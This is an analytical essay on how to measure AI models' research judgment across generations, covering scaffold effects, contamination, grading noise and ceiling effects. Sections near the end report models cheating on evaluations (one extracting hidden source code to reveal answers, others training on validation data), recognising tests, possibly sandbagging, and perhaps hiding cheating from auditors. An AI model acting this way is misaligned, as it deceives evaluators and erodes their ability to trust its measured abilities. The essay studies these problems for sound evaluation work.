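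The models' choice of questions improved much less. According to 杨, no model released before 2026 won more than half of the comparisons, and no OpenAI model from any year did. Astra 6.1 and 6.2 did worse than some of OpenAI's less powerful models. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder's papers, and its advantage evidently didn't carry over to its successor, Fable 5.2, which was also tested. Fable 5.1's result may also have been luck. If all 19 models were exactly as good as Snyder and "clearly better" means outside the usual 95% interval, at least one model would have a 38% chance of looking clearly better.

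There is a problem with the grading, too. Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. Disagreement of this kind pulls every result towards 50%. If a model's question is really better in a share w of comparisons, and graders pick the wrong one with probability e, the measured win rate is

w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e

With w at 80% and e at 40%, the model would win only 56% of the time, so a real improvement between generations could be almost invisible.

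Noise alone can't explain these results, because purely random grading would have put some of the OpenAI models above 50% and some below, and all of them were at or below it. Perhaps the AI graders shared a preference that the human graders didn't. Hall and Myers also suggest that the quality of a question in political science may not be objective, and that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. But the graders didn't know who had written which proposal, so they could only have favored human questions by picking up on clues in the text. A simpler check would be to have the same graders compare Snyder's questions with those of ordinary political scientists. If they can't agree on which of those are better either, the test can't show whether newer models are choosing better questions.

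## How much of a measured gain comes from the scaffold?

Kirgis and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in different scaffolds, so Sol's better choice of data may be partly due to its scaffold. Many comparisons between models have this problem. A change of scaffold can raise a newer model's score when the model itself is no better, and it can also hide a real improvement.

### What changes besides the model

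New tools are the most visible kind of drift, and they don't always help. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turns five recent conference papers into research tasks. It keeps each paper's data, scoring scripts and baseline methods but removes the paper's new method, so the agent has to find its own. GPT-5 averaged 39% of the papers' published scores in the usual scaffold, but only 13% with an added tool for running experiments in parallel. On one task, the agent started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The 13% apparently comes from one run per task, and GPT-5's results vary greatly between runs, so the true loss may be much smaller. A model better at coordinating jobs might have gained from the same tool.

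Context handling determines how much of its earlier work an agent can still use. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested the effect of this by interrupting runs near their midpoint. Each agent then produced the next version of its solution twice, once with its history intact and once after the researchers erased its conversation, notes and code comments. Six of the seven models scored higher on average with their history. On a scale from 0 to 1, the history added 0.145 to LongCat-2.0's score but only 0.036 to that of Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study. A scaffold that handles long histories badly would therefore hurt some models much more than others.

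Software also changes without any decision by the tester. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs in total. While they were working, OpenAI removed an option from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds. They also found that some providers replaced a model's weights under the same name without notice. A scaffold's name isn't precise enough either, because it doesn't specify the version. Li and colleagues used version 2.1.152 of Claude Code in the summer of 2026, while the Coder in *TasteVal* ran in version 2.1.201.

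Effort settings have inconsistent effects. Kapoor and colleagues compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting did the same or worse in 21. But Opus 5.0 gained a lot from higher effort on *TasteVal*. One reason may be that the amount of thinking a setting allows varies so much between studies. In Kapoor's study, "high" gave the Claude models 4,096 thinking tokens, about a sixth of what Opus 4.5 had in *TasteVal*.

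Under a spending limit, an agent's results can improve just because its scaffold lowers model fees. Jaffe and Sherburn changed their scaffold slightly to reuse stored text more efficiently, and the Researcher's model fees fell about fivefold with no change in performance. *TasteVal* doesn't cap these fees, but *ResearchGym* stopped GPT-5 after it had spent $10, so the same saving there would have let it work much longer. The extra work might not have helped, though. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another $10 and 12 hours, the agent mostly used them for retries, and its results didn't improve.

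Prompts are the remaining source of drift, and they can change the research ideas themselves.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a team tested an old model in last year's scaffold and a new model in this year's. To find out where the gain came from, the team then runs the old model in this year's scaffold and the new model in last year's. The scores are invented.

| Invented scores | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
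|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 44 |
| New model | 50 | 70 |

In the original comparison, the score rose 30 points, from 40 to 70. With the old scaffold, the new model scores only 10 points higher than the old one, so the model seems to account for 33% of the gain. With the new scaffold, it scores 26 points higher, which is 87% of the gain. Both percentages are correct, and they differ because the new scaffold adds 20 points to the new model's score but only 4 to the old one's.

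The difference between the two answers is called the interaction:

interaction = (70 − 44) − (50 − 40) = 16

These 16 points appear only when the new model and the new scaffold are used together. This could happen if the scaffold lets an agent work for several days and only the new model can use the time. The team could split them evenly, crediting 18 points in total to the model and 12 to the scaffold, but this split is a convention and doesn't explain what caused the gain.

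The interaction can also be negative. If the new scaffold raised the old model from 40 to 60 and the new model from 65 to 70, the new model's lead would shrink from 25 points to 10. A scaffold that reminds the agent to save its best version would have this effect if the new model already did so without a reminder.

On a ratio scale such as the compute multiplier, the team would divide the score with the scaffold by the score without it instead of subtracting, which can change the conclusion. Suppose a scaffold raises one model from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 0.8 to 1.2. The second gains four times as much in absolute terms, but both become 1.5 times as efficient, so there is no interaction between scaffold and model on the ratio scale.

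### One scaffold for everyone, or the best for each

The simplest policy is to run every model in one fixed scaffold. Differences in tools and prompts then can't explain a difference in scores. Li and colleagues did this with seven models on 36 long tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a model, and ran every model three times on each task. The models differed little in how reliably they turned a change into a working result, with scores from 0.880 to 0.967. They differed more in how quickly they reached strong solutions, with scores from 0.473 to 0.612. If each model had run in its own scaffold, it would be harder to say whether the second difference came from the models. (It isn't a pure measure of judgment either way, since an agent also has to implement an idea well for the score to rise.)

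A fixed scaffold still favours some models. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so testing with only one of these would have favoured one developer. A shared scaffold can also have faults. One scaffold in the study included test questions among its worked examples, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs.

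The scaffold's age matters most for a comparison across generations. GPT-4 and GPT-4o can't reliably use tools over a long run, so in the scaffold that Jaffe and Sherburn built for newer models, they might have failed before their choice of experiments mattered. But a scaffold simple enough for GPT-4 could hold back a model that can watch a training curve and cancel a bad run.

The other policy is to use the best available scaffold for each model, which comes closer to what a laboratory would get in practice. Kapoor and colleagues found that specialised scaffolds did better than a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark for reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a benchmark for fixing software bugs. But the best scaffold is often the one that somebody has spent the most time improving, and developers have little reason to keep improving scaffolds for models they no longer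 sell.

The *ResearchGym* leaderboard (Garikaparthi et al.) shows how a measured gain can mix many causes. It lists three entries, with scores as a percentage of the original papers' results.

| Model | Scaffold | Budget per run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | the team's own | $10, 12 hours (more for the best runs) | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI's Codex | $20, 24 hours | 62.1% |
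| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | $20, 24 hours | 24.0% |

The table can't show whether newer models are better researchers, because the model, scaffold and budget all change from row to row. GPT-5 is the oldest of the three models and has the highest score, but its 76.3% comes from its best run on each task, and its average over three runs is 39%. If the other two entries come from single runs, 39% is the fairer comparison, and GPT-5.2-Codex is well ahead. GPT-5.2-Codex may well be the better researcher, but its lead could also come from the scaffold or budget. Opus 4.5 produced no valid result on three of the five tasks, which count as zero, but had the highest score of all on another.

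### Crossing models with scaffolds

The two-by-two example is the smallest case of a crossed design, in which a tester runs every model in every scaffold. This is the only way to measure the interaction directly, but it is expensive. Opus 5.5 made 42 scored runs on *TasteVal*, at an average of $282 each, so testing it in one more scaffold would cost nearly $12,000. Testing 20 models in one more scaffold would take several hundred more runs, and would be possible only if their developers still offered all of them.

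A tester can also compare scores across scaffolds with fewer runs by rerunning only a few older models whenever the scaffold changes. (METR faced a similar problem when it changed its task suite.) If the older models gain 4 points in the new scaffold, the tester subtracts 4 from every new score to estimate the score in the old one. In the first invented example, this gives an estimate of 66 for the new model, but its actual score in the old scaffold was 50. The estimate is too high because the new scaffold helps the new model more than it helps the older ones. The most recent of the older models is therefore usually the best one to rerun, since it is most likely to respond to the scaffold as the new model does.

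Li and colleagues ran a small crossed test of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code. They tested each model in Claude Code, in its developer's own scaffold, and in the open-source scaffold OpenCode. Opus had only two scaffolds because Claude Code is its developer's own. The models ranked in the same order in every setting.

The scaffold affected reliability more than peak performance. A model's best score out of three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, but its average score changed more. Compared with Claude Code, the developer's own scaffold raised the average by 0.019 for GPT-5.5 and 0.055 for Kimi. GPT-5.5 was 0.076 behind Opus when both ran in Claude Code, and running each model in its own developer's scaffold closed a quarter of that gap.

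This is reassuring for anyone ranking current models, but all three models were current when the study began. Successive generations may be much closer to each other than these three are, in which case a scaffold could change their order. For example, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only 0.2 points apart in Pan and colleagues' test of research decisions.

### When the scaffold supplies the judgment

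*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) found that scaffolds affect agents' ideas as well as their execution, so a change in the quality of ideas may not come from the model. The study looked at the first five ideas in each of 11,000 runs, in which six models worked on 75 past machine-learning competitions using two scaffolds.

OpenAI's o3 had more varied ideas in one scaffold than in another. In the less varied scaffold, two standard approaches, boosted decision trees and convolutional networks, made up 70% of its first ideas, while it took four approaches to reach about the same share in the other. Across all the runs, agents with more varied ideas tended to win more medals, which the benchmark awards for scores that would have placed well in the original competition.

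To test whether variety was the cause, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the instructions for one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks. The model is usually told to produce different ideas and to increase complexity, but here it was told to produce similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one scaffold and 8.4 in another. Someone who saw only the results might have attributed the difference to one model having better research judgment than another. But asking for similar ideas is a more drastic change than most scaffold updates, so ordinary prompt changes probably matter less.

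A prompt can also provide the idea. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told GPT-5 the core idea of the paper it was trying to match, its average rose from 39% to 53%, again apparently with one run per task. On the two tasks where it implemented the idea most fully, it still did worse than the baseline methods it had started with. On another, it described the idea correctly, but its program never generated data. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that poor execution limited GPT-5 more than poor ideas did.

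Li and colleagues had Opus 4.8 improve a scaffold by observing LongCat-2.0 on three tasks and revising the instructions over four rounds. The new scaffold told the agent to find out what the scoring rewarded and to save its best verified version. After every five saved versions, it also prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

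Knowing when to change course is part of research judgment, and a timed reminder in the scaffold supplied some of that judgment. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the scaffold and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 on tasks of this type, and there was no clear gain on other types. In the main test, which covered all types of task, the best and worst of the seven models differed by 0.237. A scaffold tuned to a benchmark's tasks can produce a gain as large as the difference between two models, though much of that gain may not carry over to new work.

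Notes from earlier tasks had similarly mixed effects. In another experiment, each model wrote down lessons from a finished task and received them when it started a new one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose by 0.093, while Gemini-3.1-Pro's fell by 0.017, and the models' ranking changed. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds on a caching trick from its notes that was useless on the new task. If a developer adds this kind of memory to its scaffold when it releases a new model, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the memory's effect from the model's.

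### How much drift is there in the *TasteVal* trend?

*TasteVal* combines the two policies. Most models used the same minimal scaffold, but nearly all the reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting. Models also compressed long histories with their developer's method if there was one, and otherwise lost their oldest messages.

The simpler scaffold used for GPT-4 and GPT-4o shows the model the task and its past results on each turn, and the model only has to propose the next experiment. To check that this didn't distort the scores, Jaffe and Sherburn ran o1 and o3 in both scaffolds. They found that each model performed equally well in both, but they give no figures. The simpler scaffold therefore probably neither helps nor harms a model that can use both. GPT-4 would presumably have done worse in the standard one. A lower starting score would make growth before December 2025 look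 faster and the later acceleration smaller, but it wouldn't affect the recent three-month doubling time.

Separating the Researcher from the Coder made little difference to Opus 4.8's compute multiplier, which was 0.84 with a separate Coder and 0.80 when the model did both jobs. The ratio is 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.67. Working alone, Opus 4.8 made about three times as many training runs for about half the model fees. The comparison is slightly uneven because the separate Coder ran at a lower effort setting. The result also can't be extended to older models. o1 used Opus 4.8 as its Coder, which is a much better programmer than o1, so a series in which each model wrote its own code would probably start lower and rise more steeply.

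These ratios are easier to judge as months of progress. If the compute multiplier doubles every T months, a change that multiplies it by r is worth

months of progress = T · log₂ r

The table uses the recent doubling time of three months.

| Change | Model | Ratio r | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent → separate Coder | Opus 4.8 | 1.05 | 0.2 |
| Medium → maximum effort | Opus 5.0 | 0.97 → 1.29 = 1.33 | 1.2 |
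| Normal → forced thinking | Opus 5.0 | 1.38 | 1.4 |
| Low → maximum effort | Opus 5.0 | 0.58 → 1.29 = 2.22 | 3.5 |

The forced-thinking scaffold keeps Opus 5.0 working while its experiments run. The interval for the scaffold's effect ranges from a small loss to a gain of more than three months. Opus 5.0 was statistically indistinguishable from the newer Opus 5.5 only with this scaffold, and it then cost 42% more to run.

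The effect of effort may be larger than the table suggests. The forced-thinking version scored 2.11 on six tasks. If it was 1.38 times as efficient as the normal maximum setting on those tasks, the normal setting scored about 1.53 on them, so its score of 1.29 probably comes from all eight tasks. If the low-effort score of 0.58 comes from the same six tasks, the normal maximum setting scored about 2.6 times as high as low effort, equivalent to a little over four months of progress.

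Effort settings differ across the 20 models, which could make recent growth look faster than it is, but this probably can't explain the acceleration alone. GPT-5.2 scored 0.28 and Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 about 9.4 months later, which is 3.04 doublings, or one every 3.1 months. As a rough check, suppose GPT-5.2's "high" setting was as weak as "low" is for Opus 5.0. Removing the whole difference between low and maximum effort would then leave 1.6 to 1.9 doublings, or one every five to six months, which is still more than twice the growth rate over the 14 months before December 2025.

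Context handling is harder to rule out. Jaffe and Sherburn report no comparison between the developers' own compression methods and dropping old messages. Li and colleagues showed that losing the history can hurt performance, but they also erased the agents' notes. The effect is probably smaller on *TasteVal*, because the Researcher keeps notes in files and can reread its experiment reports. In preliminary runs, limiting histories to 200,000 tokens also made no difference to models that can hold far more. Rerunning both GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5 with the simple method of dropping old messages would show how much of the growth between them depends on context handling.

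## What if newer models have seen the task or recognise the test?

Even with a constant scaffold, a comparison across model generations is unfair if the newer models' training data included information about the tasks. A task that was new to GPT-4 in 2023 may have been on the public web for years before a developer collected the training data for a 2026 model.

In a single test of current models, contamination often does limited damage to the ranking, because the developers collected their training data at about the same time. In a series, exposure to the tasks grows with release date, just as skill is supposed to. Suppose a model solves a fraction s of the tasks it has never seen and a fraction r of those it has seen, and it has seen a share c of the test. Its expected score is

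score = (1 − c) · s + c · r

With s at 40% and r at 90% (invented numbers), a model that has seen none of the tasks scores 40%. If its three successors are no more skilled but have seen 10%, 20% and 30% of the tasks, they score 45%, 50% and 55%, and a chart would show steady progress of five points per generation.

### How an answer reaches the model

The most direct form of contamination is a solution in the training data, perhaps from a public code repository or the published logs of an earlier agent's attempt.

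An agent with web access can also look up a solution during the test. What it can find depends on the date of the run, not the model's release date, so testing old and new models at the same time removes much of the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn did this in *TasteVal*. Even o1 worked with a Coder from 2026, so it could search much the same web as Opus 5.5, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o ran in a simpler scaffold and couldn't search. A model added to the series in 2027 will have a newer web to search than the older models had, unless they are rerun alongside it.

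A later paper can also describe the winning idea without mentioning the test. Picking up the idea from such a paper is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, since good researchers read the literature too. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each human expert to review the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting the task. Knowing the answer to one particular test problem is contamination, whereas knowing methods that help with many problems is part of being a good researcher, but many papers fall somewhere in between.

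Finally, a developer can tune its models to a known test even if the models have never seen its answers, by training them on similar tasks or by keeping whichever version scores best. Pan and colleagues' small model improved a lot after training on similar tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn think that laboratories may not yet be training models directly for experimental judgment, and that the gains so far may be a by-product of general improvement. If laboratories start, *TasteVal* scores could rise faster, and it would take other tests to show whether the new skill carries over to real research.

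### One sentence can be enough

A hint about the right approach can give away most of a research task, because much of the computing budget goes on finding out which approach works. In a coding task, a programmer who knows the right approach still has to write the program.

Suppose the multilingual text-selection task has ten equally plausible ideas, each taking three GPU hours to test, and the best is to train on the noisy web pages first and save the cleanest for the end. A researcher who tries the ideas in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, or 16.5 GPU hours. A model that has read one sentence recommending the right idea needs only three, so it looks 5.5 times as efficient. A search for copied code would find nothing, because the model would describe the experiment in its own words. The fixed Coder makes the hint even more useful, since the model doesn't need the skill to implement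 the idea itself.

GPT-5 did better on *ResearchGym* when it was given the core idea of the paper it was trying to match, which is some evidence that an idea alone can help.

The damage to *TasteVal* from a few leaks of this size would be limited. The compute multiplier is a geometric mean over eight tasks, so a leak that makes a model k times as efficient on one task multiplies its overall figure by

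k^(1/8)

With k at 5.5, this is 1.24, or about a month of progress at the recent rate. Even if all eight tasks leaked in this way to Opus 5.5 and none to GPT-5.2, Opus 5.5 would gain a factor of 5.5, which is less than its measured lead of 8.2. A hint that saved much more computing time could distort the comparison more.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination comes from coding. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, which then has to pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

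OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted a code comment word for word. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced its description and fix, including the line numbers.

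OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a new parameter called edit_only, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best score on the whole test had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could therefore account for a rise of that size, though OpenAI doesn't claim it did, and earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

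Flaws in the tests made it more useful to remember the original fix. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and at least 59.4% had serious faults. Many tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so an excellent programmer could fail the problem while a much worse one who had seen the original fix passed.

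The audit doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score. It also compared three models of similar age, so it can't show how quickly exposure grows from one generation to the next. GPT-5 could see the correct fix while asking its questions, so it could have given hints, although another model checked the strongest cases for them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, so it was not a sound test despite the lower contamination.

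The audit barely covers reused AI research tasks, but models could have seen material from several of these too. The *RE-Bench* tasks are public, along with data from the human experts' attempts. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce published papers. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contestants publish the code behind their records. OpenAI uses a similar NanoGPT task to test whether its models can improve AI systems, and thezvi calls the latest score a huge jump. Models may well have learned from the published code, but that alone doesn't show that contamination caused the jump.

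### What the defences cost

Keeping the tasks secret suits a long series because the same tasks can be reused for years. *TasteVal* accepts a task only if no solution exists online and solutions to similar problems don't score highly without real changes. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks meet this standard and whether the scoring is sound. Careful work by the test's creators can't fully replace those checks. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but OpenAI later found serious faults in it.

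The tasks also become harder to keep secret as more people and models use them. Running a commercial model normally means sending the task to its developer's servers. In *TasteVal*, the Coder is an Anthropic model that also reads the test set and the scoring code. The tasks therefore stay secret only if the developers keep this material out of their training data. The risk is theoretical, but an outsider could not rule it out.

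Unpublished research questions, like those in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, don't have to stay secret permanently. Once a question's paper comes out, though, later models may have trained on it, so it is best to test several model generations on the question before then, as Lee and colleagues did with three Opus models.

Kanke instead chose very recent papers, so that agents would find little follow-up work to copy. The seven seed papers in *rTaste* came out between 3 August and 24 September 2026, and the tests began on 6 October. Each later round will need new papers, though, and the ranking of the four larger models differed between papers. A new set of seven could therefore change the ranking even if the models stayed the same. Rerunning the previous round's models on the new papers would show how much of a change came from the papers.

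Tian and colleagues' *ForeSci* freezes the literature at a cutoff date and turns off web access. This limits what a model can read during the test, but not what it learned in training. A model trained on papers from 2026 could pick the research direction that those papers showed to be successful, then justify the choice with papers from 2025. *ForeSci* also checks proprietary models' answers for explicit references to later developments, but an answer like this wouldn't contain any.

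Some defences for public tests take less work. OpenAI recommends putting the files behind a password and adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them from their training data. Canary strings work only if developers look for them, and they don't help against a later paper that describes the winning idea, since that paper won't contain the string.

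### Comparing old tasks with fresh ones

Evaluators can check any series for contamination by comparing gains on its old public tasks with gains on new tasks that match them in subject, length and difficulty. The new tasks should be too recent for either the older or the newer model to have seen. Both models then attempt both sets in the same scaffold. The scores here are invented.

| Invented scores | Old public tasks | Fresh matched tasks |
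|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 35 |
| Newer model | 60 | 47 |
| Gain | 20 | 12 |

The newer model's gain over the older one was 8 points larger on the old tasks than on the fresh tasks, which suggests that contamination inflated its progress by about that much. The newer model scored 13 points lower on the fresh tasks than on the old ones, but that drop alone would overstate the inflation. The older model also scored 5 points lower, perhaps because the fresh tasks were harder. Comparing the gains removes any difference in difficulty that affects both models equally.

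The main difficulty is having enough tasks. If each task is simply passed or failed, success rates are near 50%, and the four scores are independent, the 95% margin for the difference between the two gains is roughly

1.96 / √n

where n is the number of tasks in each set. With 100 tasks per set, the margin is about 20 points, and it takes 600 to bring it down to 8. Real comparisons do somewhat better, because both models attempt the same tasks, and continuous scores carry more information than passes and failures. Still, a second set of eight research tasks would reveal only a very large leak.

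Fresh research tasks also take a lot of work to build. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of theirs took an average of 30 hours to design and build. But this check compares models with each other, so it doesn't need a new set of human experts.

The check can miss tuning, because a developer who trains a model on many similar problems may raise its scores equally on the old and fresh sets. To find out whether the model has learned anything more general, a tester would need a different kind of research task.

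### Cheating changes the measured trend

Generations also differ in how often they break the rules of a test. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard agent scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts.

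| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If the cheating attempts counted as successes, Sol would be far ahead of both.

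Neither extreme is obviously right, because counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR believes Sol's abilities are not far beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI shared.

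METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Changing the scaffold between generations could therefore also affect the trend by changing how often models cheat.

In *TasteVal*, the same model broke the rules in only one of its 48 runs (2%). The rate was 8% for GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5.4, and 10% for Kimi K2.5. Jaffe and Sherburn's audit found no invalid official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at maximum effort. Training on the validation set was the most common offence, accounting for a third of all invalid submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rates partly to careful prompts and task design. The Researcher also can't run code, which presumably helps by leaving it fewer ways to exploit the system.

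Cheating also does less damage in *TasteVal* because each run usually contains many submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn could throw out an invalid submission and score the run on the best one left, so they didn't have to count the whole run as either a total failure or a success.

The zeros for the newest models are encouraging, but people checked only the submissions that an AI auditor had flagged. If newer models hid their cheating better, the audit would miss more of it in the models with the highest scores, and recent growth would look faster than it was. METR raises a similar concern that future models may show fewer signs of bad behaviour because they have learned to avoid detection.

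### Recognising the test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. According to thezvi, who quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Reported rates of test awareness don't rise steadily from one model to the next. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs of it in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast, a trade outlet. Forkast reports 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high effort. These figures don't reliably show a trend, because the settings may have differed and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

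Most of the concern about models recognising tests is about tests of their conduct. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported Anthropic's finding that the model generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. A research task is less vulnerable because its stated goal is the best result the model can get.

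Jaffe and Sherburn looked for signs of test awareness in 32 *TasteVal* runs, half by Fable 5.1 and half by GPT-6 Astra. They found none in what Astra wrote. Fable mentioned a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of its runs, often while considering whether the rules allowed an idea. It usually followed the stricter interpretation. In one run, it decided that a modest gain wasn't worth the risk of disqualification, so this awareness may have slightly lowered its score.

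A model could also do badly on purpose. The newsletter's author suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on biological tests, whether or not this was a conscious choice, but that is an interpretation of some weak scores. A model could instead work harder in a test than in ordinary use. To check for either, evaluators could give a model the same research problem twice, once as an obvious test and once as a routine request in the middle of other work, and compare the experiments it chooses.

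## What happens when the tasks become too easy?

A task set can stop being useful even if nobody leaks it or cheats on it. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, their scores bunch up just below the maximum, and a much better model can gain only a point or two. This is called a ceiling effect. In a floor effect, the tasks are so hard that weak and very weak models all score close to zero. Both effects distort the measured rate of progress well before scores reach 0% or 100%.

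### Equal steps, shrinking gains

Testers often use a logistic curve to relate ability to scores. If a is a model's ability and d is the difficulty of the tasks on the same scale, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

In this invented example, each model generation is exactly one step better than the one before.

| Generation | Steps above the tasks' difficulty | Expected score | Gain in points |
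|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | – |
| Second | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| Third | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| Fourth | 3 | 95% | 7 |

Ability rises steadily, but on a chart of the scores, progress would appear to be running out. A fifth generation would score 98%. On a 100-task test, that is only three more tasks than the fourth generation solved, a difference that could easily be luck.

Below 50%, the same curve makes steady progress look like acceleration. Models three, two and one steps below the tasks' difficulty would score 5%, 12% and 27%. When every model scores zero, the scores can't show progress. For example, none of the 135 papers that agents wrote on the scientists' 15 problems passed the whole checklist, so the number of complete passes couldn't show whether one model was better than another.

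A tester can undo the curve by converting each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% back into 0, 1, 2 and 3. However, the conversion magnifies errors near the top. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error is 0.2 steps for a model that scores 50% and almost 0.5 steps for one that scores 95%. The conversion also assumes that 100% is attainable. If a tenth of the tasks are faulty, a model that solves all the sound ones scores 90%, and the formula puts it only 2.2 steps above the tasks' difficulty, no matter how capable it is.

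### Tests at different distances from their ceilings

Comparing judgment with execution can give a false answer when one of the tests is too easy. Suppose a new model improves on its predecessor equally in both abilities. Its score rises from 88% to 95% on an easy execution test and from 50% to 73% on a harder judgment test. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 38 points to 22, so judgment wrongly appears to be catching up.

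A judgment test can also have a low ceiling because people disagree about the answers. On *TASTE*, other researchers' scores matched the expert labels only 77% of the time. As a rough model, suppose that 23% of the labels are wrong at random. Models that recognise the better proposal 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of the time would then score 50%, 62%, 71% and 74%. Their gain would be 24 points instead of 45, so judgment would seem to lag behind execution even if it didn't. A model could score above 77% by learning the labellers' personal preferences, but that wouldn't make it a better judge of research.

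### METR's 16-hour limit

The time horizon, as METR (2026) calculates it, avoids the percentage scale. METR's tasks would take a skilled person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the success rate at different task lengths:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Since h has no upper limit, it can keep doubling after a percentage score would have leveled off.

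But to fit the curve, METR needs tasks that a model can't solve as well as tasks it can, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Understanding AI, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is more than twice as long as any task METR had tested.

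When a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, and even results on trivial tasks can change the estimate. METR repeated the calculation assuming Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these hypothetical results were better than the real ones. The real failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

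A few tasks can also have a large effect on the estimate. Without the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did so well on the *RE-Bench* tasks. Those results could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how noisy the estimate is.

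METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite then in use. METR added the warning when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker. Two of METR's three later figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 hours and over 270 hours, are far above this limit, so they would be doubtful even without the cheating.

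### Changing the tasks partway through a series

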